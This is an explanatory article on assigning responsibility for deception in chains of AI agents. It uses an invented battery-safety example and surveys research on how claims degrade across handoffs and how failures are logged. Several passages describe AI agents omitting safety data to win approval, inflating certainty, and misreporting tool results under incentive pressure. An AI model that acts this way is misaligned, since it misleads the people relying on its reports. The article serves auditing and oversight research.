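# Allocating responsibility for deception across chains of cooperating AI agents

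## What it means for a chain of agents to deceive

A chain of AI agents is a series of AI programs in which each works from the output of the one before, and the last one's output goes to a user. Each agent is a language model, a program that generates text, running with its own instructions and often with tools such as web search. Developers build chains to review documents, process data or answer customers. If the user ends up with a false belief, deception is harder to attribute than it would be with a single agent, because the falsehood may have formed over several messages, none of which looks like a lie when read alone.

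An invented battery example shows the difficulty. A company wants to sell a battery pack, and a test record shows that 3 of 60 cells overheated for unknown reasons. Agent A reads the record and writes "probably safe if cooled, not confirmed". Agent B summarises this as "safe if cooled". Agent C tells the user, a manager who decides what goes on sale, that "tests confirm it is safe". The manager approves the pack.

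Every handoff, the message one agent passes to the next, changed something. A replaced a count of failures with a verdict but kept the doubt by including two hedges, "probably" and "not confirmed". B removed the hedges. C removed the condition about cooling and added a claim about evidence that was in no earlier message. The originator of a claim is the agent that first puts it into the chain, so A is the originator of the claim that the pack is safe if cooled, and C is the originator of the claim that tests confirm it. For the rest of the message, C is a relay, an agent that passes on a claim it did not originate.

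The same three messages fit at least four different stories:

1. A invented the test. There was no record, and A's verdict rests on nothing.
2. B saw the overheating data and left it out to get the product approved.
3. C held a record of its own that contradicted the claim, and stayed silent about it.
4. Every agent followed its instructions, and the doubt wore away. B had orders to be brief. C had orders to answer plainly and give grounds, saw only B's line, knew that B summarised test reports, and took the line for a test result.

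### What each agent can see

Each agent in a chain usually runs as a separate call to a language model. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes systems in which code coordinates several model instances, each with its own conversation. A, B and C may therefore be three copies of the same model, each given different text.

Developers can choose how much of the earlier work an agent sees. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, each agent in a sequence by default receives the previous agent's full conversation, both input and output. Developers can instead pass on only the replies, which Microsoft suggests for work such as translation. Other designs pass on even less. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent looks up an order history of more than 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) and passes on a summary of 50 to 100. The Agentic AI Foundation explains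 that agents communicating through A2A, a shared protocol, don't see each other's tools, memory, model or plan.

If the agents passed on full conversations and A's input included the test record, B and C could both read that 3 of 60 cells overheated, and C's "tests confirm" contradicts text in its own input. If they passed on only their replies, C had just three words to rely on. Variant 2, where B hid the data, requires either the first setting or that B had its own access to the test files. An investigator who doesn't know which setting applied can't say much about what any agent knew.

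### Three conditions for deception

A definition precise enough to apply agent by agent comes from work on structural causal games, which combine game theory with diagrams of what causes what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it from earlier work by Ward and other co-authors. A speaker deceives a listener about a proposition when:

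- the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision;
- the listener has a false belief about the proposition;
- the speaker does not believe the proposition.

All of these conditions must hold at once. The intention condition alone would make every honest adviser a deceiver, since advisers mean to influence decisions. It is also about influencing the decision, whereas deception in ordinary usage is about causing the belief, so on a literal reading an agent could count as a deceiver for exploiting a false belief that somebody else had planted. Sahbane and colleagues' plain-language version avoids this by requiring that the deceiver intentionally cause the false belief itself.

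One of their games illustrates the conditions. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats. The opponent sees this, then attacks or holds off, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. Suppose the opponent attacks after a retreat but not after a defence. A weak signaller then earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the opponent holds off.

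Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. The opponent believes that the signaller is strong, because it holds off and would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak. It intends the opponent to hold off, because a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 if the opponent were going to hold off anyway.

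An agent that forwards whatever it receives would send "safe if cooled" whether the pack was safe or on fire, so by this test it does not believe the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes two definitions of deception. The traditional one requires the deceiver to know or believe that the claim is false. An amended version by the philosopher Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true. Under Carson's version, Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that a dangerous bridge is safe while having no idea what state it is in. The three conditions agree with Carson. That seems right for chains, where a relay often has no view of its own, but it means that a mindless relay automatically meets the non-belief condition. Intention is then the main thing that distinguishes a deceiver from a conduit, which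 is a relay that passed a claim on faithfully and added nothing to its falsity.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) sets out the test for intention in detail. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Had the money been coming anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to collect it. He would still have wanted the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

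We can apply Bob's case to B by supposing that the manager would have approved the pack whatever B wrote. If B would then have been just as content to report the overheating, B left it out to get approval, which is variant 2. If B left it out to stay within a word limit, B would still have done so with approval guaranteed. The approval is then a side effect, like the wrecked car, even if B foresaw it.

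Some readers will find this too lenient. Ward and colleagues acknowledge a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what an agent wants. Under that notion, B is a deceiver in both cases if it knew its cut would mislead the manager. The narrower notion counts an agent as a deceiver only if its message depended on the misleading effect, which seems the more useful distinction when several agents contributed to the result. If B knowingly misled the manager for the sake of brevity, it still did its job badly, even though the narrower notion doesn't count this as deception.

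### Reading belief and intention off a language model

Saying that a chain of agents deceives does not require a theory of machine minds. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "belief" as an engineering term for a commitment that rests on evidence and guides what a system does next. They do not claim that models believe things as people do.

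There is now some evidence that the term fits real models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. Every case involved an unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether a given player was the werewolf, and "is the pack safe?" is also a yes-or-no question.

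A model's beliefs are less stable than a person's, though. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters them, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to a single running instance rather than to the model in general. If agents A, B and C in a chain are copies of one model, "the model knew about the overheating" means nothing until we specify which copy and what text it had been given.

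Intention is harder to establish. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to announce an insider trade and another to decide whether to say it will admit the trade to the user. A quarter of the time, the output announces a trade and a cover-up, but the system did not choose the cover-up for its effect on anyone. Similarly, if B dropped caveats at random, it would occasionally drop one that would have prevented a product's approval. One suspicious handoff is therefore weak evidence of intention, and distinguishing intention from accident requires testing how the agent behaves when its incentives change.

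Shkolnikov's second example, a person who reads out a misleading script, fits chains even better. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. If B's operator had instructed B never to mention test failures, the plan would have come from the operator. That would bring the operator into the case, but it wouldn't by itself clear B, since Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside.

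Some researchers avoid the problem by dropping intention. *AI Deception* (2023), by Park and colleagues, counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, looks for a listener who holds a different belief from the speaker's and acts reasonably on it, in a way that benefits the speaker or could do so. If training had rewarded C for confident answers, and C regularly strengthened whatever it received, C might be a deceiver on this account even in variant 4, where it followed its instructions. This is sensible for rating risks, because the manager ends up just as wrong whether or not anyone intended it. It is less suited to dividing responsibility, because it can classify both a B that hid data for a purpose and a C that had learned to sound sure as deceivers,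 and an investigator needs to tell them apart.

### Error, invention and silence

Ordinary error is the easiest case to separate from deception. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Some philosophers call this deceiving by mistake, but many reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and say that she misled him. In another example, Steffi truthfully tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. Chains of agents are prone to this kind of misunderstanding, as when B writes "safe if cooled" as shorthand for A's guess and C reads it as a finding.

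In variant 1, where A invents the test, A may or may not have deceived. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible falsehoods that serve no purpose. If A hallucinated the test, it originated the falsehood but deceived nobody. *AI Deception* (2025) gives signs that a fabrication has become a strategy: it grows more likely when it benefits the agent, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the listener does. A single run of the chain can't show the first two signs.

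Agents do misstate facts they have been given, and more often when they have a reason to. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,532 tasks in paired versions, one neutral and one that induced deception by adding pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict between goals. The prompts supplied the relevant facts, so ignorance could not explain a false report. On tasks that involved reporting what a tool had returned, GPT 5.6-Sol's deception rate rose from 2.2 per cent in the neutral versions to 36.8 per cent in the induced ones. On long tasks with repeated progress reports, even the best of the nine models deceived in 47.8 per cent of the induced cases. The agents worked alone, and a judging model counted misrepresentations of the supplied facts but did not test for intention as Ward and colleagues would. Still, we would expect this increase between paired versions if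 the misstatements served a goal, so it is plausible that an agent like B would hide test failures to win approval.

Deceiving, unlike lying on the traditional view, does not require a statement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists staying silent among the ways to do it. Keeping someone ignorant is arguably different from deceiving them, since no false belief results. If C had told the manager nothing about safety, the manager would only have been uninformed. But in variant 3, C says that tests confirm the pack is safe while holding a record to the contrary, and its silence about that record maintains a false belief that its statement helped create.

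A narrower definition requires the deceiver to have produced the misleading evidence. Under it, someone who writes a book to persuade Ben that there are vampires in England deceives him, but someone who gets him to read another author's book for the same purpose does not. In a chain, this would excuse any agent that knowingly forwarded another agent's false report, and an agent could avoid the charge by having another agent write the report. The three conditions contain no such exception, which is a good reason to prefer them here.

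### Who caused it, who deceived and who must answer

When a chain of agents misleads someone, who caused the false belief, who deceived and who must answer for it are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them. Whether an agent caused the false belief depends on what would have happened had it acted differently. To deceive, an agent must also intend to mislead and make a claim it does not believe. Who must answer for the result depends on duties and law, and can be a person or company that sent no message. An attempt that convinces nobody is not yet deception, so anyone who deceives must have helped to cause or sustain a false belief. But an agent can do that without deceiving, and someone who must answer for the result may have done neither.

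In variant 4, B and C both look like causes, but no agent meets the intention condition, so nobody deceived. If B had kept "not confirmed", C would have had no finding to report. If C had repeated B's line word for word, the manager would have read about cooling, not tests. Doubt is often lost in this way. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports that AI relays keep places and central figures while rapidly dropping hedges and quotes. But B cut words to be brief, C wrote to be plain, and neither would have written anything different if the approval had been certain. C also believed the claim was true.

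That is a possible finding, and an investigator should be prepared to reach it rather than settle on C because C's words were furthest from the record. The finding still requires evidence about each agent, and it leaves open whether a group can deceive when none of its members does.

It also does not mean that nobody is accountable. Li and colleagues observe that false beliefs can arise in such systems even when each component looks harmless in isolation. Existing law is poorly suited to such cases. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that a failure which spreads through a network of well-behaved agents has no proximate cause, the sufficiently direct cause that a claim for damages normally requires. Product defect claims are also difficult when every component worked to specification.

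Responsibility may not belong to the agents themselves. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that one can judge a language model's outputs by moral standards but that the model is not a fit subject of moral responsibility. If so, people or firms must be held responsible even in variant 2, where B did deceive. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to corporate law, which holds the firm liable as a single entity, not its individual employees. In variant 4, the obvious candidate is whoever told B to be brief and gave it no rule about hedges. However, *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects that tracing responsibility through many agents will more often end in a compromise than in a single culprit, and that the chain of responsibility may have no unique end. *Distributional AGI Safety* requires traceability for agents that take consequential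 actions. Without a record of the handoffs, an investigator could not tell the four variants of the battery story apart, because the manager received the same sentence in all of them.

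## What happens to a claim as agents pass it on

To judge whether any agent in the battery example lied, an investigator needs to know how much a claim usually changes as it passes through a chain of honest agents. B's omission of "not confirmed" is hardly suspicious if honest agents routinely drop expressions of doubt, but it needs explaining if they usually keep them.

Researchers study how claims change as agents pass them on with a version of the telephone game, in which each player hears the message only from the player before. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, traces the method to Bartlett's 1932 work with people. Perez and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024, and Mohamed and colleagues ran chains of machine translations in early 2025. More recent experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, two-thirds of the facts disappeared,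 and in another almost none did.

### A news story after 100 handoffs

*Lost Before Translation* has the longest chains. The researchers wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 elements in it, including names, dates, sums of money, percentages, quotes and hedges. They gave the article to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 handoffs. The researchers ran the whole chain 100 times.

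On average, 8.8 of the 26 elements survived, about a third. Almost all of the loss happened in the first 20 handoffs, after which the message was fairly stable. By the end it had shrunk to about 50 words. The model had mostly deleted material and had not invented anything to replace it.

Some kinds of information lasted much better than others. The city's name survived in every run, and the project's cost and other quantities also held up well. Dates survived about 35 per cent of the time and the council's 6-3 vote 30 per cent, and people's names survived at similar rates. Percentages, quotes and hedges mostly disappeared. Their half-lives, the number of handoffs before half of them were lost, ranged from one to three, with hedges at one.

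That last number comes from only two phrases in one article: a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", and a note that the mayor "acknowledged concerns". Neither phrase is much like "not confirmed", which describes how good the evidence is. The result is a reason to expect doubt to disappear early, but we can't use it to estimate how often a hedge like A's would disappear.

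Material kept less of its content when it shared a text with other material. The researchers also tested how well arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes survived being passed on. An environmental argument kept 34 per cent of its content when it was passed on alone, and 14 per cent when it shared a text with three other arguments. A's caveat similarly shared a line with the verdict that the reader would care about most.

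Agents also tend to lose track of who holds a view as they pass it on. One text described three perspectives on data privacy, with wording such as "one perspective emphasizes". After 100 handoffs, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained recognisable, and the model had often reorganised the disagreement into a framework of factors or principles. If A had written "the test engineer thinks it is probably safe", we would expect the mention of the engineer to disappear fairly soon, and the manager would then not know whom to ask.

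The researchers also told the last agent to write for a human reader, to see whether it could repair the damage. The number of surviving elements went from 8.7 to 8.8. This is unsurprising, since the last agent saw only the previous message and couldn't restore a caveat that an earlier agent had dropped.

Writing for a human did change the tone. The researchers sent an anxious social media post about a new job down the same kind of chain, and it still read as mainly anxious in 96 per cent of runs after 100 handoffs. Once the last agent had rewritten it for a person, that share fell to 27 per cent, and most of the rest read as hopeful. A post about a new job is very different from a safety report, but the result suggests that a warning in the battery example could survive every internal handoff and then soften when C, the only agent that writes for a person, produces the final message.

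### What happens to stated certainty

Losing a hedge makes a claim sound more certain, but passing a claim along a chain can also make it sound less certain. *Lost Before Translation* reports another experiment, which used ten short texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight with very different levels of confidence. The most hedged text used words like "speculative", and the most assertive spoke of "biological certainty". On a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty), the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 handoffs, they had all drifted to around 4.4. Hedged texts gained up to 1.78 points, and assertive ones lost up to 2.60.

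This explains B's behaviour better than C's. A chain that pulls everything towards moderate confidence would tend to make "probably safe if cooled, not confirmed" sound more certain. It would not obviously produce "tests confirm it is safe", because the chain toned down similarly assertive texts. C also added a claim about evidence, whereas the library chains mostly deleted content.

But C was doing a different job from the agents in those chains, and the job matters. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A separate model then judged whether each rewrite or its source expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which. Its verdicts matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual annotator's did.

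The models changed the level of certainty in 12.5 to 75.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. Most raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One exception was Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, which lowered the certainty of radiology findings more often than it raised it.

The highest rates came when the models rewrote a finding in newspaper style. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model began to use openings like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered", which present a tentative result as an established one. C's "tests confirm" is a similar change. C had instructions to answer plainly and give grounds, and a model that has learned how confident answers usually sound could add the phrase without intending to mislead. So C's addition doesn't prove intent, although it is further from what relays normally do than B's omission.

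Belem and colleagues also had each model rewrite its own output up to five times. Most of the change to the scientific sentences happened in the first rewrite, while the change to the radiology sentences built up over several. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. These sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per word, which may have left more to remove, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

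The models' stated beliefs about each scientific claim had no meaningful correlation with how its certainty had shifted, so models don't appear to strengthen the claims they agree with. This matters for the non-belief condition in the definition of deception. If B makes a claim sound surer, that is equally poor evidence that B believed it and that B hid doubts about it.

Human readers may prefer the result. In *Lost Before Translation*, people rated the credibility of the sweetener texts on a seven-point scale. After 100 handoffs and a final rewrite, the rating of a hedged text rose from 3.78 to 4.42, and that of an assertive text from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also thought the hedged text's level of confidence was more appropriate after the chain had made it more confident, though they had no way of knowing how much confidence the evidence deserved.

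Other participants read the library article and answered four factual questions. Those who read the original got 81 per cent right, compared with 42 per cent for those who read the version from the end of the chain. Only 1 per cent of the second group could identify the councilman who voted against the plan. The chain had usually removed the answer from their text, so the low scores mostly reflect missing information rather than forgetting. These readers did rate their version as less informative, so they had some sense that something was missing.

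It is less clear that extra credibility changes what people do. Readers of the relayed sweetener texts were no more willing to use sweeteners than readers of the originals. That finding is not very reassuring in the battery example, because the manager bases the decision almost entirely on the safety verdict.

### A chain that loses almost nothing

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, got a much more encouraging result with a different kind of text. A program generated short work briefs, each containing twelve facts, such as who owns a task, how many days the team has, or which step it must not take. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to write out the complete brief again. After each of six handoffs, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program checked its answers against the original facts.

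Zeng compared five message formats:

- ordinary prose;
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exactly as they were;
- JSON, a structured data format, with six fixed headings;
- three-part statements of subject, relation and object;
- lines that pair a label with a value.

With a strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, at least 97.3 per cent of the facts survived six handoffs in every format, and prose with the precision instruction lost none. Zeng also had the agents do some analysis before each handoff, to test whether busy agents relay less carefully, and found no measurable effect on accuracy.

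Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weak model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, did much worse, keeping between 61 and 82 per cent of the facts depending on the format. It had trouble converting prose into JSON and lost a fifth of the facts in the first handoff, but only another 4.7 percentage points over the next five. With ordinary prose, it lost 21.8 points over those same five handoffs. JSON's fixed headings may have helped by giving each fact a stable place. Prose with the precision instruction still kept more facts than JSON after six handoffs, because it lost so few at the start.

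### Why the results differ

The number of handoffs only partly explains how much is lost. Quotes and hedges in the library story had half-lives of one to three handoffs, so a chain of six would lose most of them. Model strength also matters, as Zeng's weak model shows. But Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is far more capable than a model with 1.5 billion parameters, still lost two-thirds of what the researchers tracked.

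The instructions are a better explanation. An agent told to share "the important parts" must decide what is unimportant, and if it drops "likely to increase" it is arguably doing what it was told. Zeng's agents, by contrast, had to reissue everything. Zeng also concludes that information collapses when agents are asked to transform it or when the relay is weak, and that passing text along many times isn't enough by itself to cause the collapse.

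Those two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the point, but a third changed only the instruction. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate human societies, researchers reran an earlier rumour chain of 15 agents. The original agents were told to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster.

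They also ran a chain whose agents had orders to be "as inaccurate as possible", and found no statistically significant difference between it and the chain with no accuracy instruction. This doesn't show that an agent without an accuracy instruction is about as unfaithful as one trying to garble the message. The estimate for that comparison was roughly ten times less precise than the one for removing the accuracy instruction, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also measured overall similarity of meaning, which can stay very high even when a message loses "not confirmed".

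Telling models to be accurate seems to preserve facts better than it preserves doubt. Recall was near-perfect in Zeng's experiment, but none of the example facts Zeng lists is a hedge, so we can infer little about whether "probably" would have survived. Belem and colleagues tested this more directly by telling models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The share of paraphrased scientific findings with altered certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent. The explicit instruction about certainty made increases and decreases roughly equally common, but a manager could still receive an inflated claim. Using larger models didn't reliably fix the problem either, since the biggest ones still altered certainty in 46 to 70 per cent of news-style rewrites.

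It also matters whether each agent works from the original record or only from the last summary. Liu had agents play small text-based puzzle worlds with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one life each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight lives, the chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory learned in four.

Liu then changed one thing at a time. Giving each new agent the complete record removed the loss, so changing agents did no harm by itself. Next, Liu again gave agents only a 300-character note, but let each note's writer read the full record of all earlier lives. In the worlds where the chain had lost the most, this recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries, and less from the character limit. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger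 of what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little.

Liu's agents had to work out the rules, which is harder than repeating someone else's written claim. Even so, the result suggests that C's one-line answer would have been more accurate at the same length if C could have read the test record. For B, the first thing to check is its orders. If the operator told B to be brief and didn't mention hedges, an innocent omission is quite likely, given the experiments. If B was told to pass on A's message in full and was running on a strong model, its omission would be much more surprising.

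### When an agent's job is to judge

Many agents in a chain have to assess what they receive as well as pass it on. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a three-agent system for checking political claims. A collector wrote a neutral report of the claim, an evaluator wrote a critical assessment of the report, and a decider saw only the assessment and chose a label. The 50 claims were evenly spread over five labels, from "pants on fire" to "mostly true". With GPT-4.1 mini, the decider labelled 48 per cent of the claims half true and 42 per cent barely true. It never chose "mostly true", although that was the correct label for ten claims. A single agent doing the whole job spread its answers more widely.

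Fernandez used an embedding model to find where the distinctions were lost. The model turns a text into a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each label, he averaged the positions of all the texts about claims with that label. The average distance between these positions, *S*, measures how distinguishable the labels still are. It was 0.1480 for the original claims and 0.1484 after the neutral collector, which rewrote every claim without reducing *S*. After the evaluator it was 0.1328, a loss of (0.1480 − 0.1328) / 0.1480, or 10.3 per cent.

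Fernandez then varied the evaluator's instructions, using a larger sample. *S* stayed the same when the evaluator only passed the report on. Asking the evaluator for a balanced view of the arguments for and against reduced *S* by 28.3 per cent, more than asking for criticism did. When the evaluator had to look for features that made the claim credible, *S* rose by 45 per cent, and the decider mostly chose "mostly true" and "true".

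That last variant is the most useful for the battery example. If B's role was to find reasons why a product might be safe, B could bias the manager's decision without writing a false sentence or having any goal beyond its assignment. The bias would come from whoever designed the role. The variant also shows that *S* is an incomplete warning sign, because the labels became easier to tell apart while the verdicts became biased.

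The geometric result deserves some caution. An earlier version of the paper reported a 41.7 per cent loss for the fact-checking claims, but the loss fell to 10.3 per cent after Fernandez replaced Italian prompts with English ones. The measure can also pick up changes in style and length, not just meaning. The collapse of the final labels is better supported, since it appeared in three GPT-4.1 models and again with 500 claims, though those models are now old.

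### False claims in honest hands

A chain that preserves information well will preserve false information too. Zeng tested this with the weak model by replacing one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. Three handoffs later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format, while the correct name survived in 86 to 100 per cent of matching chains without the change. The error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts.

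No agent could have been expected to catch the wrong name, because nothing else in the message contradicted it. The same is true of variant 1 of the battery example, in which A invents the test. If B and C had faithfully passed A's claim on to the manager, both would have been conduits.

A false claim can also keep other agents from reaching the right answer. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Truth Is Distributed*, using group discussions of 120 stories adapted from computer-generated ones, in which people move an object from place to place. Five agents each knew part of the story and had to pool their knowledge to work out where the object ended up. Most of the group reached the right answer in 72.50 per cent of runs when every agent was honest, but in only 14.17 per cent when one agent who had seen the final move lied about it. Both figures leave out that agent's votes.

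A second agent had also seen the final move and kept telling the truth about it. The other agents mentioned the two accounts about equally often, but by the last round 70.7 per cent of their statements endorsed the liar's version and 25.4 per cent endorsed the honest witness's.

The researchers also ran a test, using only GPT-5.5, in which one agent left before the discussion began. When it left no information, the remaining four agents reached the right answer in 93 of 120 runs, so they didn't need its help. When it left a false account, they did so in only 37, close to the result when the liar stayed and argued. In the final round, 273 honest agents across the 120 runs still referred to the false account, and 197 of them endorsed its conclusion.

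In such experiments, "honest" describes an agent's role. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), which examines whether false beliefs outlast the agents that fabricated them, notes that an honest agent can still accept and transmit false information. So the agents that repeat a falsehood most often at the end of a record may have had no part in inventing it, and the agent that invented it may have sent a single message near the start.

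*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) found falsehoods less persuasive than some other studies have. It ran debates between three benign agents and gave some of them a passage containing a false fact. An agent that disagreed with a misinformed agent was no more likely to switch to that agent's answer than to the answer of any other agent it disagreed with. Misinformed agents spread their error mainly because they disagreed with the others more often. A one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the group decided by vote, and did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true.

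Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the different kinds of fact they tested. Becker and colleagues used questions of common sense, general knowledge and morality, where an agent can fall back on what it already knows. In Yan and colleagues' stories, agents had to rely on witnesses for anything they hadn't seen themselves. The battery example is closer to the stories, because B and C couldn't work out from general knowledge how many cells overheated in a particular test. Without the record, they had little choice but to trust the message they received.

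## Finding the step at which the claim became false

Rather than blame whoever wrote the final message, an investigator has to compare the handoffs one by one and find where the claim changed. In a short chain, a person can do this by hand:

1. Collect every handoff, along with the source that the first agent worked from.
2. Split each message into single claims that could be true or false independently, and keep conditions and words such as "probably" with the claim they qualify.
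3. Match each claim to its predecessor in the earlier messages.
4. Label the change as kept, strengthened, weakened, contradicted, added or dropped.

In the battery example, A's line "probably safe if cooled, not confirmed" contains two claims, one about the pack and one about the evidence. The table tracks both claims and the overheating count in the test record (the numbers are illustrative).

| Claim about | Test record | A | B | C |
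|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 3 of 60 cells, cause unknown | dropped | absent | absent |
| Safety | no verdict | added: "probably safe if cooled" | strengthened: "safe if cooled" | strengthened: "safe" |
| Evidence of safety | none | added: "not confirmed" | dropped | added: "tests confirm" |

B is the first agent to claim more than the evidence supports, because nothing in the record establishes that cooling makes the pack safe. B's claim could still turn out to be true. C's message is the first that is certainly false. No test confirmed the pack's safety, so the message would be false even if no pack ever overheated again. A's omission of the count matters too, because only the count would have let a later reader check the verdict.

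Claims are worth matching to all the earlier messages, not just the last one. C's "tests confirm" is an addition to B's line, which didn't mention evidence, but a contradiction of A's. If C saw only B's line, as in variant 4, it could not have known it was contradicting anything. The labels describe what happened to a claim, so an investigator needs other evidence to establish what an agent knew.

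*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) automates a similar comparison. A model estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then judges how the later step used up to two of them. The later step should stay true to what its source meant, present doubtful information as doubtful, and do what the task asked. An agent that introduces an error commits a "breach", while one that only passes on an existing error has "inherited" it. In one case, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ends up in the final answer. The misreading is the breach, and the final answer inherits the error. In the battery example, B would commit a breach by removing the doubt. If C had then repeated "safe if cooled" word for word, it would only have inherited the error.

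Guo and colleagues found that knowing which messages an agent relied on gave mixed improvements by itself. Adding judgements about how agents used those messages raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four sets of failed runs they tested. A breach still does not prove that a step caused the failure. In one set of runs with deliberately injected errors, 59.5 per cent of steps with a breach were also labelled, by people or automatically, as responsible for the failure, compared with 11.9 per cent in naturally occurring failures.

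### What the log has to contain

An investigator who has only the agents' outputs will sometimes be stuck. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failed runs from an earlier collection that had kept only outputs. They concluded that developers could not reliably say what went wrong in at least 21 per cent of them. Their own collection of 220 failures records much more about each step:

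- its place in the order, and which agent acted;
- the agent's complete input, including the task and any messages from other agents;
- its output;
- the raw log of any tool it used, with the arguments and results.

The log also stores each agent's instructions and tools, and the design of the whole system. It should include the exact model version too, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone tries to reproduce the failure.

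These fields distinguish most variants of the battery example. A's tool log would show whether A ever opened a test record, which settles whether variant 1 occurred. C's input would show whether C had a record that contradicted its answer, as in variant 3. B's input would show whether B had seen the overheating data, but not why B left it out.

The log should also show whether an agent wrote the final message. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written. Human labelers still blamed an agent for these failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the test and the software environment before blaming an agent.

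W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a vocabulary for such records. Its three basic categories are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes that use or produce data) and agents (people or programs responsible for activities). In the battery example, the test record and the three messages are entities, each act of writing is an activity, and A, B and C are agents. B's act of writing "used" A's message and "generated" B's message, which is "attributed to" B. An investigator can follow these links back from the manager's sentence to the test record.

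*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding categories for the agent, each tool use and each model call. The record of a model call includes the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. This lets an investigator distinguish an agent that received bad information from one that misused good information. The paper applies the scheme to a metal 3D printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent's decision about one layer informs its decision about the next. If a layer goes wrong, engineers can use the record to trace where the bad data originated and which decisions it passed through. The preliminary evaluation showed that this tracing is possible, but did not measure how much faster people find errors with the record.

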